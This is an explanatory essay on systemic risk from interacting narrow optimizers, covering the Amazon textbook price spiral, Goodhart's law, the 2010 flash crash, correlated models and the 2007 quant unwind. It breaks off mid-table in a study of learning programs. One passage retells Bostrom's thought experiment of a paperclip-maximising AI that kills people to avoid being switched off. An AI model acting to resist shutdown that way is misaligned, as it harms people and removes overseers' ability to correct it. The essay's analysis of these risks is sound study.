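# Interacting Narrow Optimizers and Systemic Risk Without General Agents

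## Narrow models, proxy targets and harm that no single model causes

A narrow optimizer is a program or trained model that pursues one measurable target in one domain and has no model of the wider system it acts in. Examples include programs that reprice goods on a shopping site, sell a block of futures, recommend rents or reorder stock. These programs share markets, roads and supply chains, and the output of one often becomes the input of another. Researchers who study systemic risk ask whether such programs can do serious harm together when each works as its builders intended and none of them plans anything. The question predates AI, and Grey and Segerie (2025) give the 2008 financial crisis as an example in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. No single bank's decision caused the crisis, but many institutions made individually reasonable choices that together threatened the entire system.

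### Two booksellers

The simplest real case involved almost no intelligence, only the pricing of an out-of-print textbook. Michael Eisen's *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how a researcher in his Berkeley biology lab went to Amazon in spring 2011 to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*. Fifteen used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies were listed at $1,730,045.91 and, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, $2,198,177.95. Eisen first thought it was a joke, but both sellers looked legitimate, and the prices looked random enough to suggest that a computer had set them. When he reloaded the page the next day, both prices had gone up.

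Eisen kept watching and worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller named profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of a seller named bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. The two factors multiply to about 1.2684, so each full round raised both prices by roughly 27%. Starting from $2,198,177.95, two rounds give the $3,536,675 Eisen noted at the end of the second day, and eight more give a price within about $50 of the peak, $23,698,655.93, on April 18.

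Either rule is harmless against a fixed price. If bordeebook had stayed at $100, profnath would have gone to $99.83 and stopped. If profnath had stayed at $100, bordeebook would have stopped at $127.06. The prices kept growing because each rule responded to the other. Engineers describe a loop like this by its feedback gain, which is how much of a disturbance returns after one trip round. A disturbance grows whenever the gain is above 1 in magnitude, and here an extra dollar on bordeebook's price came back the next day as an extra $1.27. Given profnath's factor, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17% would have pushed the gain above 1. With a gain below 1, two pure ratio rules with no floor would have driven the prices towards zero.

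Such rules were ordinary commercial tools. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) cites a *Financial Times* report that sellers could buy software to keep their prices, for example, $1 below their rivals'. If two sellers both use that rule, they together lower the price by $2 each round until one reaches its price floor, if it has one.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) distinguishes systems that mix reinforcing and inhibiting feedback, which tend to settle, from systems with only one kind, which tend toward runaway change. Most markets have some inhibiting feedback, such as the unsold stock that discourages a shopkeeper from raising prices. Neither repricing rule took sales as an input, so weeks without a sale had no effect on the prices they set. At one round of repricing a day, prices starting from an ordinary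 $134.97 would reach $23 million in about 51 days.

The escalation ended, Eisen supposes, when a person noticed it. On April 19 profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, still 1.27 times as high. There was almost no damage, and a lab that needed the book could buy a used copy cheaply. The case is good evidence for the mechanism but very weak evidence about the scale of harm it can cause.

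### When the target stops tracking the goal

Profnath presumably wanted to sell a book, and slightly undercutting the only other new copy is normally a good way to do that. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, which would explain the markup. Each program therefore targeted a price ratio that its seller didn't care about in itself. The ratio was a proxy, a measurable quantity used as the target in place of what people want. Both programs repeatedly hit their target ratios almost exactly, even when the prices had reached several million dollars and neither seller was going to sell anything.

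The general observation is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist who made it about monetary policy in 1975. As Goodhart (2006) states it, a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. In the popular version, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The law is only a tendency, and people often use proxies without disaster, so it helps to know when they fail.

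Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* illustrates the conditions with a small example. Suppose people value happiness *x* and beauty *y*, and want the total *x* + *y* to be as high as possible. Resources are limited, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. The best reachable state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so a program maximises *x* alone. If it starts at *x* = *y* = 3, where the total is 6, it can raise *x* to about 3.58 without lowering *y*, which brings the total to 6.58. After that, it can raise *x* only by lowering *y*, and it finishes with *x* at about 4.25, *y* at zero and a total of 4.25. Because the proxy and the goal rise together at first, someone who checked during that period would conclude that the proxy works.

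The example illustrates a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell: if every feature uses some resource and the process settles at a state that maximises the proxy, every feature that the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. Neth objects that this does not yet show harm. If the same program starts at *x* = *y* = 2, it reaches the same corner, but the total rises from 4 to 4.25. The amount of harm depends on the starting point and on how low the neglected feature can go.

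A proxy can also fail by chance. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) studies an optimizer that selects ever more strictly for a high proxy score when that score differs from the goal by some error. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, a very high score still usually indicates a good outcome, and optimization stays useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, the top scores are mostly due to error, and further optimization becomes useless or, in the worst of the cases studied, harmful.

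All of this can happen with a single program. Interacting programs can also create externalities, where one party's choice harms others and its own target does not include that harm. An externality resembles the neglected *y* in Neth's example, except that someone else bears the loss. Each time bordeebook raised its price, it also raised the number that profnath used to set its next price, and neither program had a term for its effect on the other.

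Externalities can cause harm without a feedback loop. In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) gives a model in which each of several agents controls one variable and uses it as its own metric. The agents share a goal but cannot see one another's variables. The goal improves with the sum of the variables up to a threshold and turns negative beyond it. With ten agents, a threshold of 100 and the model's constant set to zero, the goal has a value of 100 when each variable is at 10. If each agent then raises its variable to 11, the sum becomes 110 and the goal drops to −110, even though all ten metrics have improved. Manheim calls this accidental steering and compares it to fleets that each fish their own region. Each crew can see its local catch, but none observes the whole population, which collapses. He also cites Eisen's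 booksellers as proof that runaway dynamics can occur in the simplest of settings.

### What the claim is, and what it leaves out

Systemic risk here means the risk that a whole system, such as a market or a supply network, fails or does harm because of how its parts interact. The idea comes from finance. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) trace it through Kaufman and Scott, who contrasted breakdowns of an entire system with breakdowns of its components, to Schwarcz, who after 2008 stressed successive losses along a chain of institutions. The EU's AI Act uses the phrase differently. It ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Hacker and colleagues object that this locates the risk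 in a single model and may overlook smaller systems deep within critical infrastructure. The two repricing rules, which each perform one multiplication per day, would fall far below the Act's threshold.

The claim has three parts: each component does what its builders made it to do, the harm appears only in the components' combined effect, and no component represents or seeks that effect. The booksellers' algorithms seem to meet all three conditions. But Eisen notes that the algorithms had no built-in sanity check, and a price ceiling in either program would have ended the spiral, so the problem may just have been two badly designed programs.

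"Works as specified" is an unreliable standard, because after any accident somebody can say that the specification should have been better. It is more useful to ask whether testing the component alone would have exposed the problem. A tester who gave profnath's or bordeebook's rule ordinary prices would have seen sensible answers. The missing ceiling becomes dangerous only once the other seller's program supplies the input. A single faulty model is different. Manheim mentions a program that was supposed to sort a list but returned an empty one, and another that deleted the file containing the correct answers. Those programs fail on their own, so testing them in isolation is the right way to catch the problem.

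Deliberate misuse is also a different matter, though it can exploit the same weakness. Manheim's example is Enron and the electricity markets that set prices by a known optimisation procedure. The owner of a power plant could schedule maintenance to move those prices in its own favour, and Enron did so legally. The pricing procedure worked as designed, but someone understood its overall effect and deliberately influenced it. Readers of Eisen's post quickly suggested similar tricks for getting discounts out of badly built pricing programs. Outsiders can find it hard to tell misuse from accident, since both might produce the same price record.

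*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) retells the best-known story about dangerous AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Such a system might kill people to prevent them from switching it off, or to use their bodies as raw material. Its goal is as narrow as bordeebook's, but it is a general agent, a single AI system that can plan and act towards goals across many domains. It has to predict what people will do in order to get round them, whereas bordeebook's program contained no representation of customers or of anyone who might turn it off.

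### Sudden harm and slow harm

Interacting programs can do harm within minutes or over years, and the speed greatly affects how people find out and what they can do. Darius and colleagues give a blackout in an AI-run power grid as an example of sudden harm. Their example of slow harm is growing polarisation, which they attribute to the interplay of media, ranking algorithms and public opinion. Grey and Segerie count the 2010 flash crash, a stock-market plunge that reversed within the hour, among the sudden cases. Sudden harm happens at an identifiable time, and everybody can see that something went wrong. Existing institutions often survive to repair the damage, although they cannot undo the deaths that a long blackout can cause.

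Slow harm usually has no moment when anyone could raise the alarm, because each step looks like an ordinary business decision. By the time the combined effect is visible, people may have reorganised their work and expectations around it. Reversing it then means persuading many parties to give up something each still finds useful. Slow harm is also much harder to prove, because a ten-year trend has many possible causes besides software.

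The two kinds can occur in the same sequence of events. In Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis about existential risk, many small AI-caused disruptions wear down society's resilience until a triggering event brings an unrecoverable collapse. She argues for it by analysing scenarios, so it describes a possible path without measuring how likely that path is. Whether a failure is fast or slow also depends partly on the timescale used to judge it. The price of the fly book rose in public view for at least ten days, a long time for a computer, and one correction fixed it the day after the peak.

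In 2026 narrow models run alongside people and general agents built on large language models. A world with only narrow optimizers, or only the task-focused AI services that the engineer Eric Drexler has described, is therefore a limiting case. It helps isolate a mechanism, because if harm arises even there, general intelligence is not necessary for it. It is less clear what happens when a general agent joins the loop. The agent might reject two million dollars as too high a price for any textbook, or it might treat the other seller's price as good evidence of what the book is worth.

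## The 2010 flash crash, step by step

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share indices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes and then rose again almost as quickly. This flash crash involved thousands of trading accounts and many programs that reacted within seconds, whereas each bookseller's program acted once a day. It is also much better documented. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), preserves its executive summary, which times the main events to the second.

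### Futures, order books and liquidity

The crash began in the market for E-minis, a type of futures contract. A futures contract commits two parties to settle up on a later date according to the price of something, in this case the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each E-mini was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that day. Someone who owns shares and fears a fall can hedge by selling E-minis, because if the index drops, the gain on the contracts offsets the loss on the shares. This is much quicker than selling the shares of hundreds of companies.

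E-minis trade only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The exchange's computer keeps an order book, a list of the orders waiting to buy or sell at each price. A seller can join the list and wait, or sell immediately to the highest bidder. Suppose buyers are waiting for 100 contracts at each of three prices: 1,100.00, 1,099.75 and 1,099.50. Selling 50 contracts immediately leaves the best price at 1,100.00, but selling 250 uses up the orders at the first two prices, and the last 50 contracts sell at 1,099.50.

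Liquidity is how much traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. One measure is depth, the quantity of orders waiting near the current price. Volume is the number of contracts that change hands over some period, and it can be high when liquidity is low. If traders pass the same ten contracts along a hundred times, volume reaches a thousand even though no new buyers have arrived.

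### From 2:32 to 3:08

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%, and the waiting buy orders for E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The regulators did not name the seller, but Mother Jones (2010) and other outlets identified it as Waddell & Reed Financial, of Kansas. The firm used an execution algorithm, a program that feeds a large order into the market in small pieces, and set it to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. Within the past year the firm had made a sale at least as large, using a combination of manual trading and algorithms based on price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that earlier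 sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes for the 75,000 sold on May 6.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very often and rarely hold a position for long, were probably among the first buyers. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, more than a third of the total. The sell program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, and the E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes.

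There were still too few buyers who wanted to keep the contracts, so high-frequency traders increasingly sold to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. The price dropped another 1.7% in those 15 seconds, and the waiting buy orders fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

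Arbitrageurs, who trade on gaps between the prices of two things that should be worth the same, had meanwhile spread the fall to the share market. When E-minis became cheap relative to shares, they bought E-minis and sold shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Each trade helped close the gap but also moved some of the selling pressure into shares. SPY lost more than 6% in the four and a half minutes to 2:45:27. Such fast links between markets are an example of what the sociologist Charles Perrow called tight coupling, in which a fault spreads before anyone can step in.

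At 2:45:28 the exchange's computer stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) explains that this pause starts when stop orders, which turn into sales once the price falls to a chosen level, would push the price outside a preset range. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Selling pressure eased somewhat, buyers returned, and the price stabilised and began to climb. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop.

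The worst disruption in many individual shares came after the E-mini had begun to recover. Firms that normally quote both a buying and a selling price had set their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far. Their staff then had to work out whether the data were wrong, whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them with an unwanted position, or whether there had been some catastrophe unknown to them. Some firms resumed quoting at worse prices or for smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew. Retail investors kept sending orders to sell at any price. In some shares the only bids left were stub quotes, placeholder prices that firms post only to satisfy a duty to quote and don't expect to trade at. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, sold for one cent, and some buyers of other companies' shares paid $100,000 per share.

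Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel them all. These trades made the crash famous, but over 98% of the about 2 billion shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

### Volume as a stand-in for liquidity

Each of these programs followed a proxy that worked well enough on most days, and none needed to malfunction for the crash to happen. The entries below for high-frequency trading and arbitrage are inferences from how the firms traded, because their code is secret.

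| Program | Owner's aim | Proxy | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell program | Hedge $4.1 billion of shares quickly at a tolerable price | 9% of the last minute's volume | Price, time and the number of willing buyers |
| High-frequency trading | Frequent small profits at low risk | A small net holding | Whether similar programs were selling at the same moment |
| Arbitrage | Profit from mispricing | The gap between futures and share prices | Whether the share market could absorb the sales |
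| Automatic pauses at trading firms | Avoid trading on bad data or in a crisis | A price move beyond a set limit | The effect of many firms pausing together |
| Stop-loss orders | Limit an investor's loss | A price at which to start selling | The price the sale would fetch |

The sell program's proxy was the most damaging. Selling a fixed share of volume is normally cautious, because a busy market tends to have plenty of buyers and the program slows down when trading thins out. But on May 6, volume rose while liquidity fell. Volume per minute during the crash and recovery was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, as Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) report in *The Flash Crash*. Market depth at the low point was down by more than 99%. The program sold faster as volume rose, and it had no input for depth. The CFTC and SEC staff also concluded that high volume "is not necessarily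 a reliable indicator of market liquidity".

The program's own sales were also part of the volume it measured. A toy model, offered only as an illustration, shows what this can do. Let *s* be the number of contracts the program sells this minute, and let *B* be the number that other people trade for their own reasons. Suppose each contract the program sells sets off *k* further trades as its first buyer passes it on. Total volume this minute is then *B* + (1 + *k*)*s*, and the program's sales next minute are

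0.09 × (*B* + (1 + *k*)*s*).

An extra contract sold this minute therefore adds 0.09 × (1 + *k*) contracts to the next minute's sales. This feedback gain is 0.09 if nobody passes contracts on, and it exceeds 1 once *k* is above about 10.

Suppose *B* is 15,000 contracts a minute, roughly the pace of E-mini trading between 2:30 and 2:35 in CME's figures, and the program's settings stay fixed while *k* varies. With *k* at zero, the program's sales level off near 1,480 a minute, and the order takes about 51 minutes. With *k* at 5, they level off near 2,930, and the order takes about 27 minutes. With *k* at 12, they never level off. The program sells 1,350 contracts in the first minute, then about 2,930, 4,780 and 6,940 in the next three, and finishes the order in the ninth.

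Public figures allow a rough guess at the real gain. About 1.08 million E-minis traded between 2:30 and 3:00, some 14 times the size of the sell order. If trading had stayed at the pace of the first five minutes, the total would have been about 443,000, so the excess was about 634,000, or 8.5 contracts for each one in the order. Even if the sell program had caused all of that extra trading, the average gain would have been about 0.76. This is an overestimate, because many other people wanted to sell that afternoon. So the loop probably amplified the selling without running away by itself, at least on average. A gain of 0.76 would still eventually multiply a steady inflow of orders by about four.

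The timing of the sales also suggests that the loop was not solely to blame. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes while prices fell, then the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes, up to 2:51, as prices rose. The market absorbed this selling, which was almost three times as fast as during the fall, because buyers had returned. A rule that set the pace of sales by the number of waiting buy orders would have sold little at 2:45 and more a few minutes later.

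### Sixteen fast accounts among 15,422

The public quickly suspected high-frequency traders. Kirilenko, Kyle and their co-authors, some of whom had worked at the CFTC, could test this suspicion with a confidential record of every regular trade in the main E-mini contract from May 3 to May 6. The record identified the accounts on both sides of each trade and showed which one had traded against an order already in the book.

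The economists sorted the 15,422 accounts active on May 6 by how they traded, since E-mini traders have no official roles. They first identified accounts that had bought and sold throughout the previous three days while keeping their net holdings small, and labelled the 16 most active High Frequency Traders and the other 179 Market Makers. These accounts kept their labels even if they behaved differently on May 6, so the labels did not presuppose how they traded during the crash. Another 1,263 accounts were Fundamental Buyers and 1,276 were Fundamental Sellers, meaning that they ended the day with a net position of at least 15% of what they had traded. The 6,880 Small Traders each traded fewer than ten contracts. The remaining 5,808 were Opportunistic Traders, a mixed group that probably included the arbitrageurs.

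The selling far exceeded the capacity of the usual middlemen. While prices fell, Fundamental Sellers sold about 84,000 contracts net and Fundamental Buyers bought about 50,000, leaving a gap of 34,000. The High Frequency Traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the Market Makers never more than 1,500. Opportunistic Traders took up about 31,000, and many of them probably sold shares at the same time.

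The economists then compared each group's holdings with price changes, second by second. Market Makers traded differently during the crash than on the three days before, but High Frequency Traders did not, at least while prices were falling. According to the 2014 draft, nobody could pick out May 6 from a chart of High Frequency Traders' holdings without the dates and prices. This result is relevant to systemic risk because it means the fastest programs contributed to the crash while behaving normally by this measure.

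The draft uses an example to explain how fast traders could have made the crash worse. Only 100 contracts' worth of buy orders remain at 1,000.00, and the price is about to drop. Fast traders sell into those last orders, then immediately offer to buy at 999.75. If the selling continues, they buy back 100 contracts a quarter of a point lower and make $1,250. If it stops, they can usually buy back at the price they sold at. On a calm day, this only makes the price change a few milliseconds sooner. When everyone is selling, the same tactic speeds up each step down, and slower market makers keep losing money and hold less. The trading data fit this description. On May 3–5, High Frequency Traders accounted for 34% of the buying that filled waiting sell orders, but 58% of it in the last 100 contracts before a price rise.

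In the draft, Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". In the final version, accepted by the *Journal of Finance* in 2016, they stress instead that trading patterns did not change, and they draw no causal conclusion from the comparison because prices and holdings affect each other. Their data also give some reason to doubt that fast traders amplified the crash. Fast traders made about 39% of the last sales before a price drop on May 6, compared with about 55% on the previous days, and Opportunistic Traders made up most of the difference. It is therefore plausible that high-frequency trading worsened the crash, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it did not start the crash.

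The data are also hard to check. The 2014 draft says the CFTC cut off academic access after the first results came out, and that other researchers would probably never be able to validate those results. The regulators had used the study's preliminary analysis in their own account, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. The record contained only completed trades, so it could not show orders that traders placed and then withdrew.

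### Who or what was to blame

Waddell & Reed denied that its trades had disrupted the market. In a statement quoted by the trade publication FOW in *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the firm said it was one of about 250 firms trading E-minis during the sell-off and had sold only about 1% of the day's volume. It added that the market normally absorbed trades of this size easily, that the price had rallied during its sale, and that the gap between the best buying and selling prices had widened for less than a second.

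Most of this is accurate but not conclusive. The day's total volume is the wrong comparison for an order that took 20 minutes. During the fall, the program's 35,000 contracts made up about 42% of net selling by Fundamental Sellers, and slightly exceeded the gap between their selling and the buyers' purchases. The price did rally during the sale, but only in its second half. A narrow gap between the best buying and selling prices means only that the next contract will trade cheaply, not that the next thousand will. The firm's better point is that many others were selling too. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", and mentioned the bad news from Europe and the shortage of buyers before the order arrived.

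Analysts disagreed about how the program sold. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that it only placed offers and waited for buyers to accept them. If so, it would not itself have used up the waiting buy orders. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's trades, found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. They also suggest that the arbitrage link between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash, which would have removed some of the E-mini's most important buyers.

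Four days after the crash, CME Group argued that its own futures had traded in an orderly way and that the trouble came from share exchanges with different rules. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share that moved too fast, but orders could then go to other exchanges that kept trading with fewer buyers. Accenture fits this explanation well. The New York exchange slowed trading in its shares at 2:46:10, and the price fell to one cent less than two minutes later. Procter & Gamble also hit its low after such a slowdown. But 3M, CME's third example, reached its low almost five minutes before the New York exchange intervened.

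Fragmentation probably explains much of what happened to individual shares and funds, but it cannot explain the fall in the E-mini, which trades on one platform and dropped first. CME Group also had a stake in the question, and its description of the futures market as resilient is hard to reconcile with the collapse in waiting buy orders that the regulators later reported.

In *The Telltale Trade*, a column in the trade press, Daly denied that there was a systemic problem and blamed the crash on a badly timed trade with a "fire-and-forget algorithm". This is partly right, because the mutual fund had used a better method before, and anyone reading the algorithm's settings could see that they ignored price. But the algorithm was a standard product in wide use and, like the booksellers' rules, would have looked sensible if tested on its own. Daly's explanation also covers only the E-mini, since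 the fund's settings cannot explain why so many other firms' systems withdrew from shares that the fund was not selling.

The last major dispute began in April 2015, when US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. According to the authorities, his program kept large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they looked real but rarely traded. He used it on May 6 and many other days. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud.

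His conviction does not show that he caused the crash. By the authorities' account, he switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, and the same tactic produced no crash on other days. His orders could still have contributed. Programs that use the order book to estimate what people want to buy and sell would have registered his orders as heavy selling, and this may have discouraged buyers before the mutual fund's order arrived. The trading record that Kirilenko and colleagues used could not have shown this effect, because most of his orders never became trades. If the authorities were right about his influence, the crash was partly the result of deliberate manipulation of narrow programs, which makes it a less pure example of unintended harm.

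### Later crashes

Smaller events of this kind seem to be common. Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, searched stock-price records from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, in which the price changed in the same direction at least ten times in a row. They found 18,520, or about 14 per trading day across all the stocks. They attribute these moves to crowds of competing algorithms acting too fast for people to intervene. Their evidence is indirect, because price records do not identify the traders, and one large order in a thin market can produce the same pattern.

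Two larger episodes happened in markets that traders considered very liquid. On October 15, 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by about 0.16 percentage points and rebounded within twelve minutes, with no news that could explain it. Kirilenko and colleagues comment that the flash crash had seemed an isolated event until then. On October 7, 2016, the British pound lost about 9% against the dollar in early Asian trading, when few people were at their desks, and soon regained most of it. Investigators did not attribute either episode to a single cause. These episodes make it harder to treat the 2010 crash as a freak accident, but they do not prove that the same loop caused all three.

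Almost everything known about the programs of May 6 suggests that they followed fixed rules. A CME Group paper on automated trading from the same period defines an algorithm as any "pre-defined step-by-step process", and the 9% setting fits that definition. Some high-frequency firms may have used statistical models trained on past data, but no public evidence shows that learning played a part. A trained model might have learned that its own sales move the price, or it might have learned from years of calm trading that high volume means plenty of buyers and made the same mistake as the fixed rule.

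The damage was also limited. Investors whose trades fell just short of the 60% limit had to accept the prices they got, and many people lost some trust in the market. But prices recovered within the hour because enough people had their own idea of what the shares were worth and eventually had time to act on it. Kirilenko and colleagues judge in their 2014 draft that such events probably do little harm to how markets allocate money and risk.

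## Many models making the same decision at once

The programs of May 6, 2010 had different jobs and made one another's jobs harder. Programs can also do harm by doing the same job in the same way, so that they all sell at once or all turn down the same applicant. This can happen even if their builders didn't copy one another.

### How separately built models become alike

Shared data is the most obvious cause. Two funds that train forecasting models on the same twenty years of share prices will find many of the same patterns. Foucault, Gambacorta and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, warn that similar models trained on overlapping data may lead institutions to take the same risks at the same time, which makes booms and slumps larger.

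Firms can also buy from the same supplier. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, point out that AI companies need computing power, skilled staff and data, all of which are scarce and favour large firms. They expect this to leave a few big vendors and a risk of algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models, so their errors coincide. Foucault and colleagues cite an industry survey that found 94% of banks expected to rely even more on outside suppliers of AI.

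Similar targets also make models more likely to reach the same decision. If clients judge every fund manager by the same measure of return and risk, the managers' models will tend to choose similar portfolios even when they start from different data.

Similar risk limits matter most in a crisis, because they make firms trade at the same time. Suppose a firm caps the size of a position multiplied by its volatility, a measure of how much its price has recently moved. If volatility doubles, a firm at its cap must sell half the position, whatever it thinks the asset is worth. A hundred firms with this rule will sell together, and their sales will raise volatility again. Danielsson and Uthemann call this risk endogenous, because it comes from market participants reacting to one another. Statistical estimates based on past prices mostly miss it until a crisis is under way.

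Similar decisions do no harm when they are right. Everyone should sell the shares of a company that is about to fail. Shared mistakes are the problem, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose *n* funds each estimate the value of a share with a typical error (a standard deviation) of *σ*, and any two funds' errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The typical error of the funds' average estimate is then

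*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

If 100 funds each make an estimate with an error of 10%, and the errors are independent, the average estimate is off by only about 1% because overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average is off by about 5.5%, which makes it about as accurate as the average of three independent estimates. Adding another 9,900 funds would hardly reduce that error.

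### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the week of August 6, 2007, several large funds that used computer models to pick shares suffered extraordinary losses, while the rest of the stock market showed little sign of trouble. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) tried to explain the losses without access to the funds' records.

The funds were market-neutral. Each used statistical models to choose a large group of shares to buy and another to sell short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back later at a lower price. Because the two sides were equal in value, a general rise or fall in the market roughly cancelled out, and the fund earned the difference between the two groups' returns. Many of these funds ranked shares on well-known measures, such as how cheap a share was relative to the company's assets, so their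 holdings overlapped even though each firm kept its models secret.

Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy that buys the shares that have recently done worst and shorts those that have done best. Its average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, probably in part because more money was being traded on the same patterns. Funds borrowed to increase their profits from the small difference between the two groups of shares, and as returns fell, a fund had to borrow more to keep up its old profits.

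Khandani and Lo's unwind hypothesis is that at least one large fund or bank trading desk closed a portfolio of this kind in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage-related investments. It sold the shares it owned, which pushed their prices down, and bought back the shares it had shorted, which pushed their prices up. Any fund with similar holdings lost money on both the shares it owned and the shares it had shorted.

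One liquidation could force others. A hypothetical fund has $100 million of capital, $400 million of shares bought and $400 million sold short. If the shares it bought fall by 1% and the shares it sold short rise by 1%, the fund loses $8 million and has $92 million left. Its positions still total $800 million, or 8.7 times its capital. To get back to 8 times, it must close $64 million of them by selling the falling shares and buying back the rising ones. Those trades cause losses at the next fund with the same positions. These losses are an externality because the first fund bears none of them.

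The simulated strategy lost 1.16% on Tuesday, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, when its normal daily variation was about 0.5%. The S&P 500 index rose on both Tuesday and Wednesday. A fund with the borrowing just described would have lost about a quarter of its capital over the three days. On Friday the strategy gained 5.92%, so a fund that had kept its positions would have won back most of the loss, while one that had cut them on Thursday would have missed much of the recovery. Goldman Sachs and outside investors put $3 billion into Goldman's Global Equity Opportunities fund after the fund lost about 30%.

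The timing fits the hypothesis well, but a simulation cannot identify who sold. In a follow-up published in 2011, Khandani and Lo used trading records and found signs that similar portfolios had been shrinking since July, and that traders who normally smooth out short-term price moves seemed to withdraw from August 8. So crowded holdings were probably only part of the cause, and low liquidity made the damage worse. People probably ordered many of the cuts themselves, but the models contributed by leading separate firms to hold much the same positions.

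### A run by programs that learn from experience

The funds in August 2007 used models largely designed by people. *Ex Machina*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, studies programs that learn for themselves when to leave a fund.

In their game, 50 investors each own one share in a mutual fund. Twenty of them never act. The other 30 must choose between redeeming, which pays 1 now, and staying for a later payoff. That payoff depends on the fundamental, *θ*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the strength of the fund's investments. It also depends on how many others leave, because the fund has to sell 1.25 worth of investments to pay out 1. If *W* investors redeem, each one who stays receives

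2*θ* × (50 − 1.25*W*)/(50 − *W*).

At *θ* = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems but only 0.79 if the other 29 active investors do, so it makes sense to stay if the others stay and redeem if they redeem. Below 0.5, staying pays less than 1 even if everyone else stays. Above about 0.76, which the paper gives as 0.77, staying pays more than 1 even if all the others redeem. In a second version of the game, the investments pay in full with probability *θ* and otherwise default and pay nothing. The average payoff is the same, so the theory predicts no change for investors who care only about averages.

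Anand and colleagues first gave the decisions to Q-learning programs. Q-learning is a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the payoff of each action in each situation. Here each learner had a table with 75 rows, for different levels of *θ*, and two columns, for redeeming and staying. After each play it updated the entry for the action it had taken:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × payoff received.

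The other entry stayed the same. (Q-learning usually also counts the value of the situation that an action leads to, but this game ends after one choice.) A learner mostly took the action with the higher estimate but sometimes picked at random so that it would try both. It almost always picked at random at the start of training, and did so less than 1% of the time by the end. The economists ran the training 25 times, with 30 learners and 500,000 plays each time. Each learner made about 100,000 of its choices at random. No learner had the payoff formula or any representation of the other learners, so they closely fit the definition of a narrow optimizer.

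For comparison, the economists put the same choice to 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They gave each copy a written description of the game and repeated the exercise three times.

The table below gives the share of active investors who redeemed. Its boundaries are approximate because Anand and colleagues mostly present these results as curves.

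| Fundamental *θ* | Q-learners, no default risk | Q-learners, default risk | Language models, either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | All | All | All |
| 0.50 to 0.56 | All | All | Some |
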